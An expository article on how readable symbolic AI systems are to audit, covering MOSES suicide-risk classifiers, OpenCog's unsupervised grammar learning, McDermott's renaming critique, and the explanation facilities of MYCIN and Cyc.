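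- The notes contain "overdose", "weapons", "withdrawal", "superficial", "prescribe", "lowest", "olanzapine" (an antipsychotic drug) or "nystagmus" (an involuntary eye movement). One of these words is enough.
- The notes contain "stomach", while "bring", "high", "minutes" and "sat" are all absent or infrequent.
- The notes contain a word from each of two further lists, and either "stomach" or "surrogate" is absent or infrequent. One list includes "concern" and "evidence", and the other includes "albuterol" (an asthma drug) and "view".

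A clinician can see at once that a single mention of "lowest" puts a patient in the suicide group, and can object that even a note about the lowest dose of a drug would do this.

But the program is also easy to misread. One item in the third situation is the word "moderate" *without* the word "prescribe". Leaving out the thresholds and most of the other conditions, the structure is:

```
or(and(or(and($MODERATE !$PRESCRIBE) ...) ...)
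   ...
   $PRESCRIBE)
```

The condition `!$PRESCRIBE` can never affect the program's answer. If the word "prescribe" is present, the last line assigns the patient to the suicide group regardless, and if it is absent, the condition is always true. Someone reading from the top would still take the word's absence as a sign of suicide risk. The condition remains in the printed program despite MOSES's simplification, and Vepstas begins his explanation of the program with it.

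The words are harder to interpret than the logic. Poulin and colleagues found the predictive words "highly revealing" and consistent with the medical literature, citing "agitation" and "frightened" among others, but their table also lists "camera", "bottom", "format" and "happens" as unexplained. Vepstas's list of words that indicate the suicide group includes the misspellings "cahnge" and "consistantly", as well as "Tuscon", presumably Tucson. He explains that the learning program can easily use a rare word to pick out the few patients whose notes contain it, but that a typing error in one patient's notes will hardly help classify the next patient.

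Vepstas writes that telling noise from data by examining keywords "is not an easy task." One option is to remove the rare words before running MOSES, but when he removed all those that occurred 16 times or fewer, accuracy fell from about 56% to 50%, no better than chance. Judging words by common sense is also risky. He notes that doctors know of an association between albuterol and suicide risk, even though the drug looks irrelevant to suicide.

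So the program is much more clearly readable than grounded. "Weapons" means only that the notes contain that word, not that the patient owns any, because the word counts don't distinguish "has weapons" from "denies having weapons".

### What better accuracy costs the reader

The team measured accuracy by dividing the patients into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. Programs that used single words averaged about 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Programs that could also use pairs of words averaged 64%, with individual scores from 52% to 69%. Each average covers 100 models, scored separately and each trained from a different random starting point.

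Word pairs help because they recover some of the context that single words lose. "Negative assessment" and "positive assessment" mean opposite things, though both contain "assessment". But Poulin and colleagues say that the models with pairs are "far less human readable". One reason may be that a reader can't always tell what phrase a pair came from, because the software also paired words that had another word between them. For example, "big red balloon" produces "big balloon" as well as "red balloon".

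Letting the programs vote improves accuracy a little more. With an *ensemble* of 101 programs, the verdict that gets at least 51 votes wins. Vepstas built 100 ensembles of each size and measured how well they did:

| Programs voting | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 3.0 points |
| 11 | 65.7% | 1.5 points |
| 41 | 66.3% | 0.9 points |
| 101 | 66.8% | 1.0 point |

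Using 101 programs instead of 1 classifies only three or four more of the 139 patients correctly. The more valuable effect is that it narrows the range of scores. A single program might score anywhere from the mid-50s to 69%, and nobody can tell beforehand whether it will be good. The worst ensemble of 101 scored 63%, and the best did no better than the best single program. All these figures may be slightly too high, because Vepstas chose the settings after trying many others on the same patients.

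If each program is as long as the printed one, an ensemble of 101 contains about 2,500 conditions, which makes it much harder to read than a single program. Vepstas concedes that the individual programs in an ensemble "can remain rather opaque", because each affects the outcome only indirectly. He therefore limited each model to one program in most of his experiments, so that he could see how the programs differed.

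The programs differed a great deal. One set of 100, all trained on the same patients, used 163 words between them. Only two of those words appeared in every program, and only 17 in more than half. A doctor who asked why the system had flagged a patient could get a different explanation from each program, depending on the random number that started its search. Vepstas suggests that some of the words may be interchangeable because they tend to occur in the same notes, which would make the programs more alike than they look. He says it would take further analysis to establish this.

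An ensemble can also follow a rule that none of its members contains. Suppose one program checks only for "overdose", another only for "weapons" and another only for "withdrawal". Their majority vote flags patients whose notes contain at least two of the three words, a rule nobody would find by reading the programs separately. The combined rule is easy to work out for three programs, but in an ensemble of 101, about 2 × 10²⁹ different groups of 51 programs could form a majority.

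Software can still trace an individual verdict by listing how each program voted on a patient and which conditions were responsible. It can then remove a word from the notes and count the votes again. If 60 programs flagged the patient and 30 of them stop doing so when "superficial" is removed, a clinician learns that half of those votes depended on that word. This works for any number of programs because the computer does the counting.

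Agreement among the programs is weaker evidence than it looks. The software calculates confidence from the margin of the vote, so a verdict with at least 90% of the votes gets a confidence of 0.8 or more. In the ensemble that Vepstas examined most closely, the programs assigned 24 patients to the suicide group by a majority that large, but six of those patients belonged to the psychiatric group. All 101 programs had learned from the same few patients, so their votes are not independent evidence, just as copies of one observation are not independent evidence in PLN.

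### Checking whether two programs agree

An auditor will sometimes want to know whether two programs are the same rule, for example when a developer has simplified one and claims that its behavior hasn't changed. The most direct way to compare Boolean programs is to try every combination of inputs. The clinic's rule about missed appointments has three inputs and eight combinations, so a person can check them on paper. The printed suicide program has 23 input words and 8,388,608 combinations, which a computer can check very quickly. That would confirm that deleting `!$PRESCRIBE` doesn't change the program's output.

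Each new input doubles the number of combinations to check. An ensemble that used 163 words would have about 10⁴⁹ combinations, too many for any computer to try. Cleverer methods often avoid most of this work, but no known method is fast for every pair of formulas. A single combination on which two programs disagree proves that they differ, and anyone can check it, whereas proving that they agree requires ruling out every possible disagreement.

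This problem is *coNP-complete*, so it is at least as hard as any problem in which a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most researchers doubt that a fast general method exists. This also limits MOSES's simplification, because if a fast procedure always rewrote equivalent programs in the same form, one could solve the problem by simplifying both programs and comparing the text. Leftovers like `!$PRESCRIBE` are therefore to be expected in a system that simplifies thousands of candidates quickly.

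Auditing evolved Boolean programs can be more practical than the worst case suggests. Chip designers routinely use software to check that two versions of a large circuit behave identically, and evolved Boolean programs are in a form such software can readily use. An auditor could use it to check whether adding the word "camera" could ever change the ensemble's output and, if so, to find a set of words for which it does. Trained neural networks are harder to put into this form, though researchers have proved some properties of small ones.

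These tools can only check properties that an auditor can state in terms of the inputs. A solver can't check whether the ensemble will overlook patients who hide their distress, because no input records whether a patient is hiding it. The solver also searches combinations of words that no doctor would write, so its counterexamples may not matter in a hospital.

### What people do with a readable model

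The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s pneumonia project, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in a 2015 paper on intelligible models in health care. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

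Another team had trained a system that learned readable rules from the same data. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

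The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since they had trained on the same data. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had revealed. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower score. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on pneumonia data. It also showed the asthma effect, which doctors could edit out.

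The suicide data may contain a similar problem. Vepstas found that "crying" was almost absent from the suicide group's notes and appeared mainly in the psychiatric group's. A program could therefore treat "crying" as a sign of lower risk. He suggests that the two groups may have coped differently, or that the sample was too small. But everyone in the psychiatric group had also been an inpatient, and their notes were longer, so the word may partly indicate that a patient was under close observation and receiving treatment. If so, treating it as a sign of lower risk would be dangerous in the primary-care screening that Poulin and colleagues hoped to make possible. A psychiatrist who saw `!$CRYING` in a short program could question it immediately, but would be less likely to find it among 2,500 conditions.

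In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found that people were less accurate at working through a model when it had more operations. They gave 1,000 participants models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and asked them to calculate a model's output for a given input and to say how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

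Following a model is also different from noticing when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. One group had no model to help them. The others saw a model with either two inputs or eight, and within each of these groups, half could see the formula and half saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for all four of those groups, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

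After practicing on ten apartments, participants priced twelve new ones. For each, they first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed the predictions best, as the researchers had expected. But they were no more inclined than others to follow the model when it was right, even though it was generally more accurate than they were.

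The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see a formula were *less* likely to correct these mistakes than people who saw only the predictions. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

The other two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for participants who saw a message saying that an apartment was unusual. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, participants who saw the formula with eight inputs did worst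 on several measures, including the accuracy of their own price estimates.

This result is consistent with the pneumonia case because the readers had different tasks. Caruana's researchers were experts checking a model for patterns that made no medical sense before anyone used it. The apartment buyers were laypeople who had to judge one prediction after another with the formula in front of them. A readable MOSES program is likely to be most useful to experts who examine it before use. A busy clinician who sees the program beside each patient's record may do no better than one who sees only its output, and could do worse.

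The fourth experiment also suggests that the software could flag a verdict when it depends on a word that occurs in only three patients' notes, much as the researchers flagged the odd apartments. This would take only the word counts, which MOSES already requires, and the clinician could then look at the patient's notes instead of the program.

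## Word categories learned by OpenCog's language project

The conditions in a MOSES program are words or measurements that people chose to record. OpenCog's language project tries to avoid that choice by having software work out its own grammatical categories from ordinary text. OpenCog's *Link Grammar* page compares the techniques to deep learning but describes the representation as explicitly symbolic, so the project gives an idea of what machine-written symbolic knowledge looks like.

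*Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus* (Vepstas and Goertzel, 2014) proposed the method as an alternative to hand-written grammar rules and hand-annotated texts, which both need a lot of expert labor. Vepstas built one version in the Atomspace. A team led by Anton Kolonin built another that uses text files and Python tools instead. *Unsupervised Language Learning in OpenCog* (Glushchenko and colleagues, 2018) and *Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning* (Glushchenko, Suarez, Kolonin and colleagues, 2019) describe the team's work.

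### From word pairs to categories

The software starts by counting which words occur near each other. It then calculates the *mutual information* of each pair, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose a text contains a million word pairs, of which 100 begin with "Sri" and 100 end with "Lanka". Chance would put the two together 0.01 times. If they actually occur together 95 times, that is 9,500 times the chance rate, and the mutual information is log₂ 9,500, or about 13.2. For "of the", which is frequent mainly because both words are, it might be only 2. (These counts and the ones in the next example are invented.)

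The software uses these scores to make a rough parse of each sentence. It links all the words without forming loops, choosing the links with the highest total mutual information. In "the dog chased a car", it should link "chased" to "dog" on its left and to "car" on its right, and it records that pattern for "chased". Such a pattern is a *disjunct* in Link Grammar, the theory of syntax behind the project. Vepstas and Goertzel compare it to a jigsaw piece that fits only certain neighbors. Many of these parses are wrong, so the project relies on a large body of text, in which correct patterns should recur and most mistakes should not.

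Words with similar patterns then go into the same category. Suppose "big" has linked to a following "car" 40 times and a following "dog" 30 times, while "fast" has linked to "car" 30 times and "dog" 40 times. One way to compare them is cosine similarity, which is 0 for words with no patterns in common and 1 for words with the same patterns in the same proportions. For "big" and "fast", it is (40 × 30 + 30 × 40) / (50 × 50) = 0.96, where each 50 is √(40² + 30²). A program that merges words with a similarity above 0.65 would put them in the same category.

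In slightly simplified notation, the Atomspace would then contain:

```
(MemberLink (WordNode "big")  (WordClassNode "C17"))
(MemberLink (WordNode "fast") (WordClassNode "C17"))
(Section (ctv 1 0 70)
    (WordClassNode "C17")
    (ConnectorSeq
        (Connector (WordNode "car") (ConnectorDir "+"))))
```

The two MemberLinks list the category's members. The Section records that members of C17 have linked 70 times to "car" on their right. The 70 is a raw count, so a reader can see how much evidence there is without knowing the constant k, which is needed to interpret PLN's confidence values.

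The process can then repeat with C17 in place of the separate words. Vepstas and Goertzel hoped that the software would learn finer distinctions from the absence of certain sentences. "Book" and "dog" both fit into "the ___ has", which suggests a category of nouns. But even a very large text is unlikely to contain "the book barked at the squirrel", and that absence could lead the software to separate living things from objects.

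### What the software learned

In *June 2019 Mini Dictionaries*, Vepstas (2019) measured grammars from both versions of the project. His own main English dataset came from 69.4 million uses of words in sentences and contained 445,000 distinct words and 23.4 million distinct patterns. Each combination of a word and a pattern occurred only about twice on average. He removed the rarer items and clustered the remaining 1,610 common words and 184,000 combinations.

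One run produced 675 categories, but 540 of them contained only one word. Another run, with 7,385 words, produced 3,692 categories, of which 3,326 contained only one word. So most of the categories were words that the software hadn't grouped with any others.

The categories with several members looked "quite healthy" to Vepstas when he read through them, but he had no automated way to verify this. Instead, he scored each grammar as a whole by parsing test sentences with it and comparing its links with those from Link Grammar's hand-written English dictionary. *Precision* is the share of the learned grammar's links that the dictionary also produces. *Recall* is the share of the dictionary's links that the learned grammar finds. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 if the links match perfectly.

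On sentences parents spoke to children, the grammar with 675 categories scored 0.705 for precision, 0.473 for recall and 0.566 for F1. These scores exclude the 69% of sentences that contained words the grammar didn't know. Vepstas cautioned that the dictionary records linguists' opinions about English and is sometimes wrong, so a learned grammar could lose points for parsing a sentence better than the dictionary does.

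He also made a grammar with looser categories, which accepted words with a similarity as low as 0.5. When he read these categories, he could see that many of them mixed dissimilar words. But the looser grammar had a higher F1 score on all five sets of sentences:

| Test sentences | Number scored | F1, tighter categories | F1, looser categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 562 | 0.566 | 0.603 |
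| Sample of English constructions | 82 | 0.466 | 0.487 |
| Sentences from past dictionary fixes | 774 | 0.457 | 0.501 |
| Kolonin team's "gold" set | 24 | 0.527 | 0.549 |
| Three Project Gutenberg books | 377 | 0.466 | 0.522 |

Recall rose because broader categories allow words to combine in more ways, and the gain outweighed a small loss of precision. The two grammars also merged words by different methods, though Vepstas's other runs suggested that the cutoff mattered more than the method. The categories that made more sense to a reader did not score best, so anyone who tuned the software by its scores would have chosen the grammar that is harder to understand. This is only one experiment, and Vepstas described all these grammars as a rough first cut.

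Kolonin's team got a much higher F1 score, 0.969 on the gold set, but it started from parses produced with Link Grammar's hand-written dictionary, which was also the test's answer key. Kolonin described a similar comparison in an exchange that Vepstas (2019) continued in *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora*. Such a score suggests that the clustering preserves a grammar someone has already written, but it doesn't show that the software can discover one. The score was 0.632 when the team started from parses that linked each word to its neighbors, and 0.561 with parses that a neural network had apparently helped to make.

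Vepstas concluded that the quality of the initial parses hardly matters, because their errors cancel out over enough text. But in *On Unsupervised Training of Link Grammar Based Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2022) argued that learning from word pairs alone is flawed because it ignores context, and he connected this flaw with the project's unimpressive results. Vepstas's comparison doesn't really answer this objection, because more text cancels out random errors but not errors that the method makes every time a certain construction appears.

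The work continued after 2019. Vepstas (2013), in a setup guide last updated in November 2022, reported that the software performed most of the planned steps but did not yet combine them in one continuous process. He also found Wikipedia a poor source of text because it contains few pronouns or action verbs and many lists that the software mistakes for sentences.

### What a name added afterwards is worth

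Vepstas and Goertzel's procedure includes a step that labels each category, because the program needs a label to count the category and refer to it later. A label like "C17" is enough. A person who looks at the members might prefer "adjectives", but that name would not change the software's behavior.

A name that someone gives a cluster might stop being accurate. Vepstas and Goertzel call the contents of a cluster "in a certain sense, ad hoc", since they depend on which texts the system has read, and later rounds of clustering revise them. If someone names C17 "adjectives" and the system adds "very" and "quite" to it after reading another thousand novels, the name no longer describes every word in the cluster.

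Some categories have no good name. Clark's thesis, *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, describes a similar experiment on 12 million words of British English. The program sorted words into 77 classes, and Clark arranged some of these under headings by hand. Many were easy to recognize, such as first names and prepositions, but one was a collection of rare words with unusual patterns, and another contained words that begin fixed pairs, like "Nez" in "Nez Perce" and "Khmer" in "Khmer Rouge".

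The label people choose for a group of words can fit some of them poorly. Principia Cybernetica Web, a site about systems theory, lists word clusters from another experiment, each with an "intuitive label". The "Movement" cluster contains "action", "change", "movement", "road" and "car". Roads don't move, and "Transport" would fit "road" and "car" better than "action" and "change". Someone who saw only the label would probably not guess that the cluster included "road". The labels that researchers give to features in neural networks raise the same problem.

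A name is more useful when an auditor treats it as a prediction. If C17 contains adjectives, most of its members should occur after "seems" and "very", which the auditor can check in the stored patterns. If only half the members do, the name is misleading. This check takes more work than naming the category from its first five words, but software can do much of it.

Even an accurate name like "adjectives" describes only how the words behave in sentences. Vepstas and Goertzel's proposal includes no way to build a model of the world outside the text, and they thought the learning might well fail soon after it had dealt with syntax. A system could therefore learn that "red" goes before "car" without being able to recognize a red car.

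### McDermott's renaming test

Readers of symbolic systems have long been too easily impressed by the names in them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he accuses a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" of "merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

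He applied the same test to stored knowledge. An example of his that appears in *Truly Part of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes three atoms in OpenCog's notation:

```
(InheritanceLink
    (ConceptNode "happiness")
    (ConceptNode "state-of-mind"))
```

McDermott replaced "state-of-mind" with "G1073", and Yudkowsky went further by suggesting random symbols for all the English names. The atoms then become:

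```
(InheritanceLink
    (ConceptNode "G1072")
    (ConceptNode "G1073"))
```

All that remains is that one thing is a kind of another. The same three atoms could just as well mean that salmon are fish or that a mortgage is a loan. A reader who thought the original atoms contained some knowledge of happiness had supplied that knowledge themselves.

More atoms would narrow down what G1072 could mean. If it also had links to smiling, winning and birthdays, and those had links to camera images and calendar dates, someone could eventually work out what it stood for. Without such links, the reader knows only how the atoms are connected to each other.

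The learned category does better on this test than McDermott's example. Its name, "C17", is already arbitrary, so replacing it with "G1073" loses no information. A reader can still see that its members are "big" and "fast" and that they come before "car". The parser matches the names of the WordNodes against actual text, so if someone renamed "big" to "G1074", the parser would no longer recognize the word in a sentence.

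So a learned atom can look more obscure than a hand-written one but be more closely tied to evidence. The word "happiness" on a hand-written atom may reflect only its author's intentions. The learned atom C17 summarizes 140 observations, which a person can check in the text if the system recorded where they came from.

If we replaced every word in the learned grammar with a random symbol, a linguist might still recognize parts of it. A small group of very common symbols that keep appearing before members of a very large group would probably be words like "the" and "a" before nouns. But the linguist couldn't distinguish "hot" from "cold", because they occur in nearly the same positions and the grammar contains little other information about words.

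### What an audit would cost

Suppose an auditor reads an Atomspace of one million atoms, spending ten seconds on each. That would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. To check for harmful combinations, the auditor would also have to examine about 500 billion pairs of atoms, which at ten seconds per pair would take one person almost 700,000 working years.

The atoms in most of those pairs are unrelated, so the auditor could skip those pairs. If each atom connects directly to 20 others, there are only 10 million connected pairs. Checking them would still take about 14 working years, and some faults involve three or more atoms.

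At a minute each, one person could read all 675 categories from the language project's smaller run in about 11 hours. The full dataset has 31.9 million word-pattern combinations, which would take about 44 years of full-time work at ten seconds each. One person can therefore check which words the software grouped together, but not all the evidence it used to group them.

Software should arguably do most of this reading, since all the atoms are in an explicit format and a query can examine every one. Vepstas did something like this when he removed every combination that contained a connector with nothing to link to. This reduced the vocabulary from 445,000 words to 438,000, and nobody had to inspect the 7,000 removed words to know that the parser couldn't use them.

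A query as simple as counting the atoms in a database can also expose record-keeping errors. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, hosts a copy of Vepstas's log of his experiments from 2021 and 2022. In one database, a summary listed 7.4 million word pairs, but the database contained only 3.4 million atoms. Vepstas concluded that the summary dated from before he had trimmed the data.

The log also records a bug in the handling of quotation marks that had put bad data in the database files from the start. Vepstas knew about the bad data but had not found the bug. Queries can locate malformed atoms, but not necessarily the code that produced them. In another set of experiments, the clustering got through 100 to 200 merges, after which Vepstas described it as "blah". Having all the categories in explicit form evidently didn't make these problems easy to fix.

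*Type checks* catch a different sort of mistake. A type specifies which kinds of items can go together. In Link Grammar, for example, a subject connector can join only a matching connector on a verb. A program can therefore automatically reject a structure that makes "the" the subject of "chased", however high its score.

An auditor can estimate how common other faults are by reading 1,000 randomly chosen atoms, which takes under three hours. If 50 of them are wrong, the error rate in the whole Atomspace is probably between about 3.5% and 6.5%. But if only ten atoms out of a million are dangerous, the sample has about a 1% chance of including any of them. A sample with no errors would be compatible with as many as 3,000 bad atoms in the full million.

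These methods work much less well when an atom is well formed and common but misleading. Suppose the software puts "increase" and "decrease" in one category because both often come before "the dose", "the price" and "the speed". The category is grammatically correct, but Vepstas and Goertzel also suggest that a system can treat categories as sets of synonyms. A later process that treated these two words as interchangeable could turn "decrease the dose" into "increase the dose".

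A type check would not flag the category, since both words are verbs that take the same objects. A reviewer checking the grammar of a random sample might see the category but would approve it. The error appears only when the system applies a rule about synonyms to the category. An auditor who anticipated this problem could use a list of known opposites to find categories that contain both members of a pair. This search would be fast even on a huge Atomspace, but it would miss opposites that weren't on the list, such as a pair of technical terms from pharmacology.

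### Whether a clear learning method stays clear

The language project's method takes a few paragraphs to explain, but its output contains millions of items. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wyeth (2025) argued that we should expect something like this from any powerful learning system. He was responding to the hope that people could make AGI safe by writing a beautiful, well-understood algorithm for intelligence. He thought a fairly short algorithm might exist, but that it would learn and modify itself until "it looks like noise".

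Wyeth called his argument "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". Part of it comes from experience with neural networks, whose training procedures are fairly simple but which become extremely complicated as they learn. He also cited Shane Legg's proof that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. A perfectly compressed file looks random because compression has removed every regularity, so if understanding is a form of compression, a system that understands a great deal might also look random from the outside.

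Wyeth's most technical point was Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm because a much faster one always exists. He took this as a sign that programs get more complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible. A commenter replied that the speedups in the theorem come from storing answers that no program could compute, and that there is a fastest algorithm among those that standard mathematics can prove correct. If the commenter is right, the theorem gives little reason to expect that practical systems will become unreadable.

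Another commenter asked where an elegant AGI would store a fact like "tires are usually black". If programmers wrote all such facts into the source code, it would be enormous and hard to understand. If the system learned them, its source code could be short and clear, but GPT-3's source code was also short and clear. This is a good objection to judging a system's transparency by its code, but OpenCog's proponents also want the learned facts themselves to be readable atoms. The language project only partly supports them. Its software learned patterns that people can read, but it was still far from learning anything about tires.

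The comment most relevant to OpenCog quotes a writer called Kaarel on systems with a fixed, understandable structure in which learning only fills in the content, including a world model with prearranged kinds of entities. Kaarel claims that such a system will either accomplish little or work in ways its designers don't understand, even if they think they do. He compares them to someone who knows the starting conditions and laws of a universe but doesn't understand the life that arises in it. He offers no proof. So far the language project is compatible with his view, since its categories are fairly easy to understand and its parsing is poor. Testing whether understandability and parsing can improve together would require a much more capable version.

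Some commenters saw more value in a clear design. One pointed out that it can block particular failures. An AI with suitable bounds on its probabilities couldn't fall for a stranger who promises an astronomically large reward at astronomically small odds. OpenCog's developers could similarly forbid any process from treating two words as synonyms just because they share a grammatical category. That would prevent the mistake about the dose, and nobody would have to search for opposites. But the same commenter added that understanding a system well often just means "you know how the AI will kill you," and that safety means blocking every failure.

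Wyeth thought that safety depends on what an algorithm optimizes, and that simple code doesn't necessarily make this easy to determine. In Vepstas and Goertzel's proposal, the objective is unusually easy to determine. The software should keep a category if it shortens the total description of the text and dissolve it otherwise. Grouping "increase" and "decrease" shortens the description, so by this standard the software should group them.

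## MYCIN and Cyc: knowledge bases written by people

The language project's output was hard to audit partly because it was so large and partly because software had written it. People wrote and named most of the knowledge in MYCIN and Cyc, so these systems help separate the two difficulties. MYCIN had a few hundred rules, so neither size nor machine authorship can explain any trouble in understanding it. Cyc has tens of millions of statements, so if a problem appears in Cyc but not in MYCIN, size is a likely cause.

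### Asking MYCIN why

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s. It asked a doctor about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs. Its developers wanted it to explain its recommendations. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its advice.

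William Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, prints one of the rules. In slightly shortened form, it is:

```
RULE543
IF    the infection is meningitis
 and  only circumstantial evidence is available
 and  the infection is bacterial
 and  the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN  there is evidence for E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2)
      and one other bacterium
```

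The numbers are *certainty factors*, which rate how strongly MYCIN should favor each conclusion.

In Clancey's example, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defenses against infection. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on, which is that a patient who isn't a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces another rule, that a patient who isn't immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. A third WHY leads to Rule 543.

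The doctor then answers no, and MYCIN concludes that J. Smith has not received corticosteroids, without prompting the doctor about them. A reader of this chain can see the danger that a doctor might answer no because they hadn't heard about a colleague's prescription, and MYCIN would then rule out steroids with complete certainty. The trace shows which two rules someone would have to change to prevent this.

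MYCIN could also explain why it had not used a rule. When the doctor asked afterwards whether it had considered steroids, MYCIN replied that Rule 543 could have used that fact, but that the rule's fourth condition was already false. A PLN derivation would not show why a rule was not used. MYCIN could answer because it tried every rule that might settle a question, which is practical with a few hundred rules.

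### A rule without its reason

Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He published his analysis as a Stanford report, *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), and as a journal article in 1983. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight.

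Anyone can read this rule, and its words have their ordinary meanings, but it doesn't include the reason. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolors the teeth, and doctors avoid it because people don't want that discoloration. MYCIN contained none of this explanation. A student who typed WHY would learn only which rule needed the patient's age and what that rule would conclude.

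The reason for a rule matters most when someone has to decide whether to make an exception. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only suitable drug available. A doctor who knows that the risk is stained teeth will probably prescribe it, but one who has only the rule can't tell whether the harm would be minor or fatal. The rule also doesn't show how exact its age limit is. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey's look back on his work, gives the age as seven.

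Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example. A MYCIN rule recommended combining carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another antibiotic, but did not state that the two drugs reinforce each other against certain serious infections.

Some rules also had misleading conditions. One began by requiring that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic, though age had nothing to do with how alcohol affects infection. The rule's author assumed that children aren't alcoholics and added the age condition so that users wouldn't have to answer a pointless question about a child's drinking. Clancey reports that certainty factors were also ambiguous, because they generally mixed the probability of a cause with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* might therefore be high because the bacterium is common, or because missing it would be dangerous. PLN's designers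 avoid this confusion by defining strength as a probability.

Writing down the reasons for the rules would have been hard. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. And a satisfying explanation may be false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited the explanation, though the sign remained useful.

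Clancey partly succeeded. He wrote a program that restated the conditions of 40 meningitis rules as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site and multiplies there. Its explanation of the rule about alcoholics was that they are more likely to breathe in organisms from the mouth and throat, and are less able to fight infection. He and Letsinger then redesigned MYCIN's knowledge for teaching in *NEOMYCIN*. By 1993 Clancey was more cautious about such explanations, describing them in his notes as after-the-fact rationales that help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

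OpenCog addresses one of Clancey's complaints about MYCIN. He described its rules as "links without labels" because they could connect two facts without recording how the facts were related. Atoms have types, so an Atomspace can record that one thing is a part, a kind or a cause of another. But a person or process still has to supply the causal links. Suppose a system learned from 10,000 prescriptions that doctors don't give tetracycline to young children. It could store that link with a strength of 0.99 and a complete inference history leading back to every prescription, but the history wouldn't include the reason, which is that tetracycline can stain developing teeth.

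### What Cyc contains

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), he first planned to spend ten years encoding 400 encyclopedia articles, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. The work is still unfinished. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the effort at four decades and 2,000 person-years, and the result at tens of millions of hand-written statements. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, gives a figure of about 25 million in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

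Lenat and Marcus give the example of a sentence about a horse that someone led into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader can tell that the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. Cyc's staff would make this knowledge as general as they could and write it in a logical language called CycL. "Horses have heads" would become "animals have heads", and they would add that an animal normally has only one. A software tool warns them if a new statement appears to contradict an old one.

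Generalizing this way also makes auditing easier. Cyc would need on the order of a hundred million separate statements to record that moose aren't mice, mice aren't trout, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, its developers connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other. A person can check that rule in a few minutes. Learning software may find the exceptions and special cases without finding the general rule that covers them.

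Most statements in Cyc are true only by default, and many are true only in some settings. Cyc therefore divides them among *contexts*, of which about 10,000 have names. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one, without contradiction. Contexts also keep statements short, since a statement in the 2023 context needn't repeat the year. But to understand a statement, a reader has to know its context, including the assumptions it inherits from broader contexts. Davis cites a report that the hierarchy is 50 levels deep in places, and asks whether this is deliberate or careless.

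Cyc also divides its reasoning among specialized modules. It had 20 of them in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. A third handles chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States", and so on up to the Milky Way. It works out all the consequences of these chains in advance, so it can look up in a single step whether Austin is in the Milky Way.

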